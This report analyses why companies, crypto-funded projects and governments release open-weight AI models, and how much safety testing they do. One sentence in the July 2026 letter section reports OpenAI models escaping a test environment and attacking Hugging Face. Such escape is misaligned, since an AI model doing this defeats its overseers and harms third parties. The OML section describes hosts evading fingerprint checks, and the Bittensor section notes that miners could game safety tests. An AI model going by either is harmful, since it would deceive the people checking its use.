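Two products are complements when people want more of one because the other has become cheaper, as with printers and ink. For an open model, the argument has four steps:

1. A developer publishes the weights, and competition between hosts pushes the price of using the model towards the cost of computing.
2. Companies start to use AI for tasks that weren't worth the old price.
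3. The extra use requires more chips, servers and electricity.
4. The companies that sell those things earn more, even if nobody pays for the model.

According to DIGITIMES, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credits the release of DeepSeek-R1 with speeding up the development of AI applications and raising demand for computing infrastructure, chips and energy. Demand for chips was already growing fast, so it is hard to say how much R1 added.

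A simple condition shows when a release pays for itself:

q·p·D > C + L

D is the extra spending on the complement, q is the share of that spending that goes to the company, and p is the company's profit margin. C is the cost of developing the model, and L is the profit the company loses if customers switch from its paid models to the free one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $200 million and does not reduce the developer's paid sales. A chip maker that receives 80% of the new spending the release creates, and keeps half of that as profit, needs $500 million of new spending to break even. A cloud company that receives 20% and keeps 12% of that as profit needs about $8.3 billion. The table applies the same reasoning to the five companies.

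| Company | Main paid products | How an open model could help | Sales it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips | More organisations need hardware to run and adapt models | Few, if the model runs best on its chips |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Programmers who know Qwen rent Alibaba's servers | Hosting fees, when they choose another cloud |
| Meta | Advertising | Outsiders improve technology that Meta uses in its apps | Paid access to its Muse models |
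| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Gemma users rent Google's servers | Paid access to Gemini |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to closed models | Reaches customers who need a private copy, and discourages rivals | Paid access to its GPT models |

NVIDIA has the strongest case for openness because it also profits from other developers' open models when they run on its chips, without paying to develop them. OpenAI has the weakest case because an open model competes directly with what it sells.

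### NVIDIA

Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, presents NVIDIA's open models as ones that organisations can adapt with their own data and run on infrastructure they control. The October announcement introduced two Nemotron models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, alongside models for biology, robotics, business data and quantum computing. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced more models, for uses that include finance and self-driving cars. This wide range suits NVIDIA because it sells hardware to all of these industries.

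NVIDIA also has a defensive reason to support open models. Gizmodo links Huang's support for them to worry about Chinese developers, whose models dominate open releases at a time when Beijing believes its chips can compete with NVIDIA's. Z.ai already has a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. If programmers settle on models tuned for that hardware, cheap AI would increase demand for a rival's chips. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron*, NVIDIA is spending billions of dollars on open models, partly as insurance against geopolitical trouble.

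With that much money, NVIDIA could afford any of the safety practices described so far. Its visible safety work includes the NemoGuard filters. Hintze reports in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that NVIDIA plans to publish a framework for assessing AI risks in mid-December 2026, before the Nemotron 4 models due in early 2027. The framework may be a tool for business customers rather than a set of limits on NVIDIA's own releases. Nemotron 3 Ultra was one of the three open-weight models that did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in the tests Ubicloud commissioned.

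An accident involving Nemotron would probably cost NVIDIA little. Cloud companies buy its chips for their performance and are unlikely to cancel an order because someone misused a free model. Chip sales give NVIDIA plenty of money for safety, but it may feel less pressure to spend it than a company whose name is on a consumer app.

### Alibaba and Google

Alibaba (2026) is unusually explicit about its commercial reason for releasing open models. In its August 2026 results, it told investors that Qwen's open-source strategy was "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". Quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45% in a year to $7.1 billion, and AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion. Alibaba did not report how much of this came from people who first used a downloaded Qwen model, but its claim fits Jamison and Yu's estimate that Qwen was the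 only model family with a statistically clear short-run return from openness.

Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, which more than 650 outside customers use through its cloud. When a customer rents those chips to run Qwen, Alibaba keeps more of the payment than a cloud company that has to buy its chips from NVIDIA.

Alibaba reports that people have downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built over 300,000 derivative models from them. It presents these figures as a success, but the models have also spread far beyond its control, and it cannot test hundreds of thousands of modified versions for weakened safeguards.

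Lack of money does not limit Alibaba's safety work. The company ended the quarter with $69.9 billion in cash and liquid investments. OpenAI imitated a well-funded attacker to test gpt-oss, on an undisclosed budget. If Alibaba spent $10 million on a similar test, it would use about 0.014% of its cash and liquid investments. Z.ai told its investors that it completes safety assessments before publishing weights. Alibaba's summary of its results, which is much shorter, does not mention safety.

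Google bases its Gemma models on the research and technology behind Gemini, its closed model family. It also offers other developers' open models on its paid cloud service, so it can earn money from customers who prefer a rival's model. A recent version, Gemma 4 31B, has about 31 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion for Meta's largest recent open model. Releasing a small model protects Google's paid sales because it is a poor substitute for Gemini, and a small model is also less likely to give an attacker a new ability. Google therefore has both a commercial and a safety reason to keep its open models small, and it is hard to tell which one determines their size.

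Google's early safety evidence for Gemma was limited. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 releases of Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of developers estimating possible harm by how often a model refused unsafe requests. This measure does not cover retrained copies. Google may have tested Gemma 4 more thoroughly.

### Meta

The link between open models and Meta's advertising business is indirect. Meta may benefit when outsiders improve the technology behind its apps, and good free models make it less dependent on a competitor's paid ones. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, usually gives other reasons for releasing open models. In a July 2026 newspaper article, described in Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, he argued that wide distribution lets more developers help make models safer, and that it would be more dangerous for a few companies and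 the government to control powerful closed models.

For years, Meta released Llama under a licence that excluded only its largest rivals from free use, but it then turned to closed models called Muse Spark. An article in Fast Company Middle East concluded that Meta had largely given up on open models, and that Muse Spark was unlikely to become open soon because investors would not earn a return from a free product.

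The prediction failed within months, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, on 10 August 2026, along with an essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Zuckerberg wrote that the US and its allies should lead in open-source AI. In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. A company with a large advertising income can release open models even when the economics would stop a start-up from doing so, and it can also change its policy again.

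PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as Muse Spark 1.2. LLM Reference, a database of models, lists that model as available through Meta's API from 5 August, so Meta sold hosted access for 71 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI waited 11 days with Kimi K3, and Mistral waited 23 with Large 4. A long wait gives a developer time to learn how people misuse a model, but Meta has not described the wait as a safety measure.

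Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It also reports that Meta tested the model under its safety framework, which covers the most severe risks, and found that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The weights were therefore available to download before outsiders could examine the full evidence for releasing them.

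Meta's full report on the original closed model, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. It concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That conclusion does not automatically apply to downloaded weights, because Meta can monitor its assistant and change its filters but can't do the same for copies that other people run.

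Meta also made the open model easy to adopt. Seven hosting platforms offered it on the first day, and Meta optimised it to run on two connected Apple desktop computers. Frontier models are hard to run, which limits who can misuse them. Meta's work weakens that protection, although retraining the model for harm would still take more computing power than running it.

### OpenAI and gpt-oss

OpenAI has given several reasons for publishing a model that could compete with its paid ones. In April 2025, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap cited demand from customers who wanted to adapt a model, run it on their own machines or keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). When gpt-oss came out that August, chief executive Sam Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

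An older email suggests a more competitive motive. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 message, made public in a lawsuit, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing an open model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to raise money. He wanted to act before the start-up Stability did. A developer with this motive has a strong reason to hurry. But the email was about a different model, almost three years before gpt-oss, and OpenAI did not rush gpt-oss. In July 2025, Altman said the model needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

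Those tests included the worst-case fine-tuning study, in which Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
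|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | The best overall, but close to a rival on three of the four |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not compared |

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused anyway. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

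The work needed experts and a training system as well as computing power. For one new biology test, scientists wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and OpenAI kept 52 of these procedures. Twelve independent experts with PhDs then took the test for comparison. OpenAI also used the training system it uses for its paid models. A small open-weight developer would have had to build such a system.

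OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI then released the weights. For a version published at a 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues removed the abstract's statement that the results had contributed to this decision, and concluded instead that the additional harm from the release was limited.

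Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model with existing open models can let risk accumulate. If every developer only has to show that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one, ten releases that each add three points on a biology test would together add thirty, and no single developer would have seen a reason to stop. The researchers therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

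The results also depend on the assumed attacker, who could retrain a model but not build one from scratch. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should state such assumptions before testing, including the attacker's skills, money and time. Otherwise two developers could report that their models passed similar tests when one had assumed a much weaker attacker.

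### Whether later releases repeated the study

Developers have since published little like it. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention retraining the model for harm, and neither Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 nor Moonshot AI's for Kimi K3 gives results from such a test. Mistral came closer by giving outside testers a less moderated version of Large 4, but it did not publish a comparable study.

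OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that check text against a safety policy the user writes (Neowin, *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*). It has since concentrated on closed products. None of the nine announcements on its release page between 9 July and 4 November 2026 was for an open-weight model.

The need for such tests has grown since 2025. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, though on a different test from the ones gpt-oss failed. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that retraining gpt-oss added little to its hacking ability, but a developer cannot assume the same about a model with much better general skills.

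### Wealth, reputation and the value of speed

A rich parent company can make safety work cheaper by sharing staff and tools between products. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Meta could use the same safety framework for its open model that it needs for its closed ones. NVIDIA sells mainly hardware, so it has fewer existing safety staff and tools to share with Nemotron. A parent company also has more to lose from a scandal, at least when the public associates the model with its main product.

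Executives find it harder to justify giving staff and computing power to a model that earns nothing. A product team can point to customers who would leave if its model failed, while a team working on an open model has to argue that the model helps the company's reputation or strategy. The parent company also earns more from the business that the model supports when people adopt the model quickly, so each week that testing delays the release costs it more.

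In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a developer that bears 30% of the harm and gets no revenue from safety spends $11.0 million on safety. A well-known parent that bears 60% spends $17.9 million. If each million spent on safety also delays the release enough to cost the parent $2 million in profit from chips or cloud computing, its safety spending falls to $6.9 million, less than that of the smaller developer, which has no such loss.

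Shared expertise reduces expected harm without a much larger budget. If it makes each million dollars spent on safety 50% more effective (raising k from 0.1 to 0.15), the parent's spending rises only to $7.3 million, but the remaining expected harm falls from $50 million to $33.3 million.

Delaying an open release costs some parent companies more than others. OpenAI's paying customers could keep using its closed models while gpt-oss waited, so the delay cost it little immediate revenue. Meta was also selling access to Muse Spark 1.2 during its 71-day delay. NVIDIA may have more reason to hurry if programmers are choosing between Nemotron and a model tuned for Chinese chips, because their early choices influence which hardware they buy later.

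### The July 2026 letter

These companies also try to influence the rules for open models. On 24 July 2026, a group that included NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. NVIDIA's copy has 25 signatories, among them open-weight developers, the computer maker Dell and the security company CrowdStrike. By August, the list in Microsoft's copy had grown to more than 250, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon but not Anthropic.

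The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they give three reasons why openness could improve safety. Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss or hide. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

NVIDIA also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, with more than 25 other founding members. The alliance calls for open research and for regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Its supporters could point to that month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, because Hugging Face's response team had to use an open model.

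The argument about defenders is strong, but the letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Programmers can usually find the faulty code in ordinary software and send users a correction, but nobody can repair a model's weights so directly. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". By the time an open model's harms have been demonstrated, nobody can recall its weights.

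The letter asks policymakers to invest in shared evaluation tools but doesn't commit its signatories to testing their own models. Shared tools could help small developers that cannot afford to build their own. For NVIDIA or Microsoft, taxpayers would cover part of a cost the companies could easily pay.

### How closed developers replied

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought to ban open-weight models. His main safety concern is that release is irreversible, which matters more as models become more capable. He called for continued limits on sales of powerful chips to China and for penalties on foreign developers that do large-scale training on the outputs of Western models.

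Axios observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce its profits as it prepares to go public. The penalties it has proposed would also protect its models from copying. NVIDIA would lose sales under tighter chip controls, and it gains from almost any new model. It does not need closed developers to fail, and Fast Company Middle East reports that it was in talks to guarantee up to $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre.

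Google and OpenAI are exceptions to the rule, since both signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. Google stands to gain from open models through its cloud business, but OpenAI has no obvious complementary product to sell. Signing was easy for OpenAI, however, because it did not have to release anything. Weeks later, The Daily Upside still described OpenAI, like Anthropic, as defending closed models on safety grounds.

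A financial motive doesn't make either side wrong. The signatories and Amodei agree that nobody can recall published weights, and disagree mainly about whether the benefits to defenders justify that risk. Employees also do not always follow their employer's interests. In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the US government to create a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Meta's chief scientist signed, although Meta backed the letter opposing early restrictions on open models.

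## Funding from crypto tokens

Unlike NVIDIA or Meta, most AI projects have no profitable business that could pay for an open model. A few raise money by issuing a crypto token, a digital asset that people trade on exchanges. Crypto tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that hosts count to bill customers for using a model.

Issuing crypto tokens lets a project pay contributors before it has customers. The project creates tokens and gives them to people who supply computing power, data or improvements to a model. Contributors can sell the tokens for ordinary money if other people want them, either to use the network or because they hope the price will rise. These buyers fund the model, although a token doesn't necessarily entitle them to any of the model's revenue.

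### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in a crypto token called TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts the price at about $345 in March 2026, which made all TAO worth $3.4 billion. The network had 128 active subnets, each specialising in one task, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Within a subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score its quality. The network distributes new TAO according to the scores, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

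Safety affects miners' pay on Bittensor only if the scoring rule includes it. A subnet's creator defines both the miners' task and how validators score the results (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*), so the creator could add a safety test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two miners share 41 TAO in proportion to their scores. One works only on quality and scores 60. The other uses some of its computing power to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, and scores 50 on quality. If validators measure only quality, the careful miner receives 18.6 TAO and its rival 22.4. If the creator adds a safety test on which the careful miner scores 60 and its rival 20, and pays by the average of the two scores, the careful miner receives 23.7 TAO and its rival 17.3.

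A rule like this would give every miner a direct reason to invest in safety, but miners would learn to pass the test itself, for example by recognising its questions. Validators could run a short refusal test cheaply, whereas a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation would cost them a large part of their earnings.

Token holders have some reason to want safety, because a scandal could lower the price. But they can sell quickly, and the price often moves for reasons unrelated to safety. Brooks (2026), in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, attributes a one-day fall in November 2026 to a weak bitcoin price and a wider retreat from crypto. A subnet owner whose share was worth $10,000 a day before the fall would have received about $8,900 a day after it. Such unstable income makes it hard to employ a permanent safety team.

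### A model trained on a Bittensor subnet

Templar, a Bittensor subnet, trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model. Participants worked over ordinary internet connections and could join or leave during training without anyone's permission. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

Templar's reward system, Gauntlet, measures training progress. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, then sends back a compressed summary of the changes. A validator checks whether those changes make the model better at predicting text. This helps catch participants who send useless or damaging updates. But the check doesn't distinguish between kinds of knowledge, so a participant can earn as much for improving the model's knowledge of virology as for improving its knowledge of cooking.

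The developers also fine-tuned a chat version, which they found competitive with similar chat models. Their conclusions cover efficiency and ability, but not refusals, dangerous capabilities or retraining for harm. Covenant-72B is much smaller than Kimi K3 and probably gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Safety testing would matter more if the same method produced a model near the frontier, and the developers want to scale the method up.

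### Prime Intellect and Nous Research

Some companies associated with decentralised AI raise money from conventional investors. Prime Intellect, which became known for training models on computers in many locations, raised $130 million in July 2026. Radical Ventures led the round, and NVIDIA, Intel and Dell took part, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, describes the round as an equity financing that valued the company at $1 billion.

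Prime Intellect also has more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue. It sells computing power, training tools and evaluations, so its incentives are probably closer to a hosting company's than to a Bittensor subnet's. The funding announcement presents evaluations as a product for customers and does not describe safety tests of the company's own models.

Nous Research has stronger links to crypto investors. *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports an early round of about $20 million and a $50 million round in April 2025 led by Paradigm, a crypto investment firm. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nous raised another $90 million in October 2026 from investors including NVIDIA, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund. These were investments by venture firms, some of which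 specialise in crypto, not payments from a token network.

Nous is unusually open about wanting its models to refuse less. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Models gain points for answering in 29 categories and for refusing in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide or self-harm, but not weapons or hacking.

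| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

RefusalBench measures only whether a model refuses, not how much its answer would help an attacker, so a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Some refusals are also mistakes, as Hugging Face's response team found. A high score is better evidence of what Nous wants than of how much harm Hermes 4 could do.

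Dina reports that Nous began by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models to follow each user's views, so its preference for fewer refusals may come from its founders' beliefs as much as from its investors. The latest funding is for a business version of its Hermes agent, with which Nous promises companies privacy and a choice of models. If a customer runs the agent on another developer's model, that model's training will largely determine what the agent refuses.

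### Sentient and its "loyal" models

Sentient has venture investors and a crypto token, SENT. Its Dobby models are fine-tuned versions of Llama. Their card, *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, describes them as having a strong conviction towards personal freedom, decentralisation and crypto. The card for the largest version, *Dobby Unhinged Llama 3.3 70B*, describes the model as "community-owned" and "community-controlled", and as refusing to adopt anti-crypto or anti-freedom narratives.

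Sentient therefore wanted Dobby to refuse some requests, but mainly to protect the model's opinions. *Dobby Mini Unhinged Llama 3.1 8B*, a description by the hosting company Featherless, reports that a test called Freedom Bench measures whether the model keeps its values when users try to talk it out of them. Sentient could use a similar test to check whether a model keeps refusing to help with weapons. Featherless lists the 70-billion-parameter version's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure how dangerous a model is.

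Sentient's non-profit foundation also funds other projects. In June 2026 it announced a $42 million programme of grants and investments for open-source artificial general intelligence (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*). The foundation will choose projects based on technical ability, effect on the wider open-source community, openness and long-term potential, according to the press release in 中华网's *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026). Safety is not a separate criterion, although the foundation says its mission includes promoting alignment and safety standards. It did not say where the $42 million came from.

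The foundation requires at least one important part of each project to be open. It could also require a safety evaluation, but it promises not to restrict how grant recipients develop their projects afterwards.

### Charging for a model that anyone can download

Sentient has proposed a way to make money from downloadable models called OML, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, want anyone to be able to download a model but need the owner's permission to use it properly. In the ideal version, each input x comes with a permission code

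p = σ(h(x), k)

where h(x) is a coded form of the input that the user sends to the owner, k is the owner's secret key, and σ is the method for producing the code. The model works normally with a valid code and gives much worse answers without one.

In principle, the owner could enforce safety rules by refusing to issue codes for dangerous requests. But the owner cannot identify those requests if h(x) hides the input to protect the user's privacy, and if h(x) reveals the input, the user loses much of the privacy that makes a local copy attractive.

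The permission check also has to be hard to remove. If an ordinary program checked the code before running the model, users could delete the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that no version can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. One strong form of encryption would protect the model well but could make it 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

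Their practical version, OML 1.0, tries to detect unlicensed use after it happens. It relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions that the developer trains the model to answer in a particular way. Enforcement has three steps:

1. A host signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use of the model.
2. Checkers send secret questions to public AI services, disguised as ordinary requests.
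3. If a service gives the secret answer without a matching record of permission, its host loses the deposit.

If a host fails to report a fraction α of requests, the chance that n checks catch it is

1 − (1 − α)^n

In experiments on a model with about 7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues added around 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of ability, and roughly half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty checks would have a 92% chance of catching a host that hides 5% of its requests, or a 72% chance if each check worked only half the time.

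Hosts evade detection much more often when they deliberately try to. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host that had the weights and knew how each method worked, but not the secret questions. The host evaded all checks for eight methods, 94% of checks for another and 65% for the last, while keeping the model useful. The team included members of the OML group. In October 2026, Sentient acknowledged that its own method was among those that failed and launched a public leaderboard to test better ones (Sentient, 2026).

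Sentient deserves credit for publicising a weakness in its own product. But fingerprints mainly protect revenue, and even a perfect one would not stop a harmful answer. Cheng and colleagues accept this distinction, arguing that a developer can collect payment after the model is used but has to enforce safety rules before it answers. People checking for fingerprints also can't query a copy that a criminal runs privately.

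Reliable fingerprints could still help safety indirectly by letting investigators trace a harmful service back to the original model. They could also help the developer collect payment from every host, which would raise its capture share and give it more reason to make the weights safer if customers wanted that.

### The argument for user control

Supporters of these projects see control by a few companies as a safety problem in itself. Sentient's head of investments, Sachi Kamiya, compares leading AI companies to OPEC because they set the price of intelligence and decide who gets it. Cheng and colleagues add that a closed developer can filter requests, alter answers or replace the model without the user's consent. A user with a local copy can keep data private and rely on the model staying the same.

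These benefits are real, especially for a hospital with confidential records or a person whose government can pressure a hosting company. Refusal training addresses neither problem. But local control gives the same independence to someone planning an attack, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that developers can no longer prevent this once they publish weights.

OML would restore some of the owner's control, because the model would be "loyal" to the rules its owner sets. This is in tension with the case for user independence. Sentient proposes making the community the owner, so that case depends on how the community makes decisions.

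### Who could delay or withdraw a release

Executives at Prime Intellect and Nous can hold back a model, like those at any other company, but subnets and community-owned models have no obvious person or group to make that decision.

| Project | Who could act | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | The subnet's owner could change the rewards | Participants already have copies of the model |
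| Dobby | The Sentient Foundation, perhaps after a community vote | Hosts and users keep the copies they have downloaded |

Covenant-72B shows why open training makes staged release difficult. Anyone could join, and participants needed a copy of the model to train it, so the weights had spread before the developers published the final version. Safeguards that apply from the start, such as filtering the training data, are the most useful for such a project.

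Fireworks AI, which hosts Dobby, puts the model's number of owners at about 700,000 (*Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*). If the model caused $10 million of harm and the owners split the cost equally, each would pay about $14, assuming anyone could find them and collect it. An owner therefore has little financial reason to study a safety report before voting. Owners who hold crypto tokens may also vote against delaying a launch because they expect the launch to raise the token price, as Z.ai's share price rose when the company revealed GLM-5.

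The Sentient Foundation could probably have Dobby removed from Fireworks without waiting for 700,000 people to agree, because Fireworks lists it under an account in the foundation's name. That would help in an emergency, but it also means "community-controlled" may overstate the community's power.

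## Government and charitable funding

A government or charity can fund an open model that never earns anything, so the developer can delay a release or publish a bad test result without losing sales. The funder can also require safety tests as a condition of funding. But public funders often care more about supporting a national language, independence from foreign suppliers, or prestige than about safety.

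The table separates four arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides what the developer has to deliver.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who sets the conditions | Known safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research grant | Apertus, Switzerland | Swiss taxpayers | Research funders and the universities | Compliance with data and privacy law |
| State-backed developer | K2 Horizon, United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi's government | The developer and its state sponsor | None |
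| Government as customer | humain-m3, Saudi Arabia | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | HUMAIN, the company that ordered the model | Safety training before the weights come out |
| Charitable institute | OLMo, United States | A founder's gifts, with government and corporate grants | The institute and its donors | None |

### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Mozilla notes that the consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Much of the public contribution was time on those machines, so counting only the cash grants would understate the model's cost.

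The safeguards the developers emphasise concern the training data. They left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including sites that asked only after their pages had been collected. They also filtered out personal information and toxic text, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat documents word for word. These measures protect writers and people whose details appear online, and they help a Swiss hospital or ministry show that the model it uses is lawful. They provide little evidence of how dangerous a retrained copy would be, though a model of this size probably gives an attacker little that isn't already available from stronger open models.

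University researchers earn recognition by publishing, so full documentation can advance their careers, whereas a commercial developer that publishes its data recipe mostly helps its rivals. This difference probably explains Apertus's openness better than any special concern for safety.

### K2 Horizon

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models, founded in May 2025, released six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026. They range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and all have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *K2 Horizon* (2026) on the German technology site KIberblick. MBZUAI describes the largest as "enterprise-ready" and built to compete with leading open-weight models. A state-backed developer can pursue the same goals as a commercial one without depending on sales.

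National pride is also part of the purpose. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*, an announcement of an earlier system, calls that system a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty and describes it as open from training data to evaluation. K2 Horizon did not meet that standard at first. KIberblick found that the promised training data was still missing the day after the launch, though the institute may have published it since.

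*K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' paper, came out in November, two months after the weights, and reports far more on safety than the model cards for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On 87 tasks that test chat safety, the largest model averaged 0.900 out of a possible 1, and its predecessor, K2-V2, averaged 0.901. The new model was more truthful and refused fewer harmless requests, but the old one resisted adversarial prompts better. General ability rose sharply, so the institute's resources improved the model's abilities much more than its average safety score.

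Public developers can add safety tests for harms specific to their region. K2 Horizon, for example, scored 0.995 for refusing harmful requests specific to its region, ahead of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its developers suspect that the two Chinese models lacked the local context to recognise some of the requests as harmful. Companies with customers worldwide have little reason to write such tests for one region. However, the tests depend on who decides what counts as harmful, and a state-backed developer could include topics that its government simply wants models to avoid.

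None of these scores covers retrained copies of the model.

### The model that HUMAIN ordered

HUMAIN is a Saudi company owned entirely by the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, as Ata reports in *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*. The crown prince chairs it, according to TMTPost. HUMAIN commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese developer MiniMax and announced it on the day K2 Horizon came out. The announcement did not give a price.

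MiniMax trained its open-weight M3 model on more than a trillion additional tokens of Arabic text. The resulting model, humain-m3, has 428 billion parameters. It averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, about nine percentage points above M3 and two above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

HUMAIN stated a clearer safety condition than the other three funders. It first offered humain-m3 as a hosted research preview and planned to publish the weights in October, after "completion of safety training and alignment", according to GDN Online. This order makes sense because so much new training could have weakened M3's safeguards. But the announcement does not name a test the model must pass or specify which company does the safety training, and it includes results only for language ability.

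A customer like HUMAIN could probably have asked for more, such as a worst-case fine-tuning evaluation. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, and a national customer is valuable publicity. Its shares rose by as much as 11.3% the morning after the launch, though they closed only 1.8% higher, according to Dou in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. MiniMax would be unlikely to give up such a customer over the cost of the evaluation.

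Customers of this kind are becoming more common. 华尔街见闻 cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. The number of projects that train an open-weight model on local data more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026. One reason is fear of losing access, as happened in June when a US export-control order cut off Anthropic's closed Fable 5 model for just under three weeks.

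A government with this worry won't want to depend on filters that run on a foreign company's servers, so it has more reason than most customers to pay for safeguards built into the weights. HUMAIN's promise of safety training before release fits this reasoning, although HUMAIN has not said that this is its motive.

### The Allen Institute for AI

Ai2 began in 2014 with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and now also accepts grants. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project in which Ai2 builds open models for scientific research. Open models help NVIDIA sell chips, so charitable funding is not always separate from commercial interests.

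The project's main promise to its funders is openness. When Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, it also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Outsiders can use these to trace a behaviour back to the training documents that produced it, which they can't do with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

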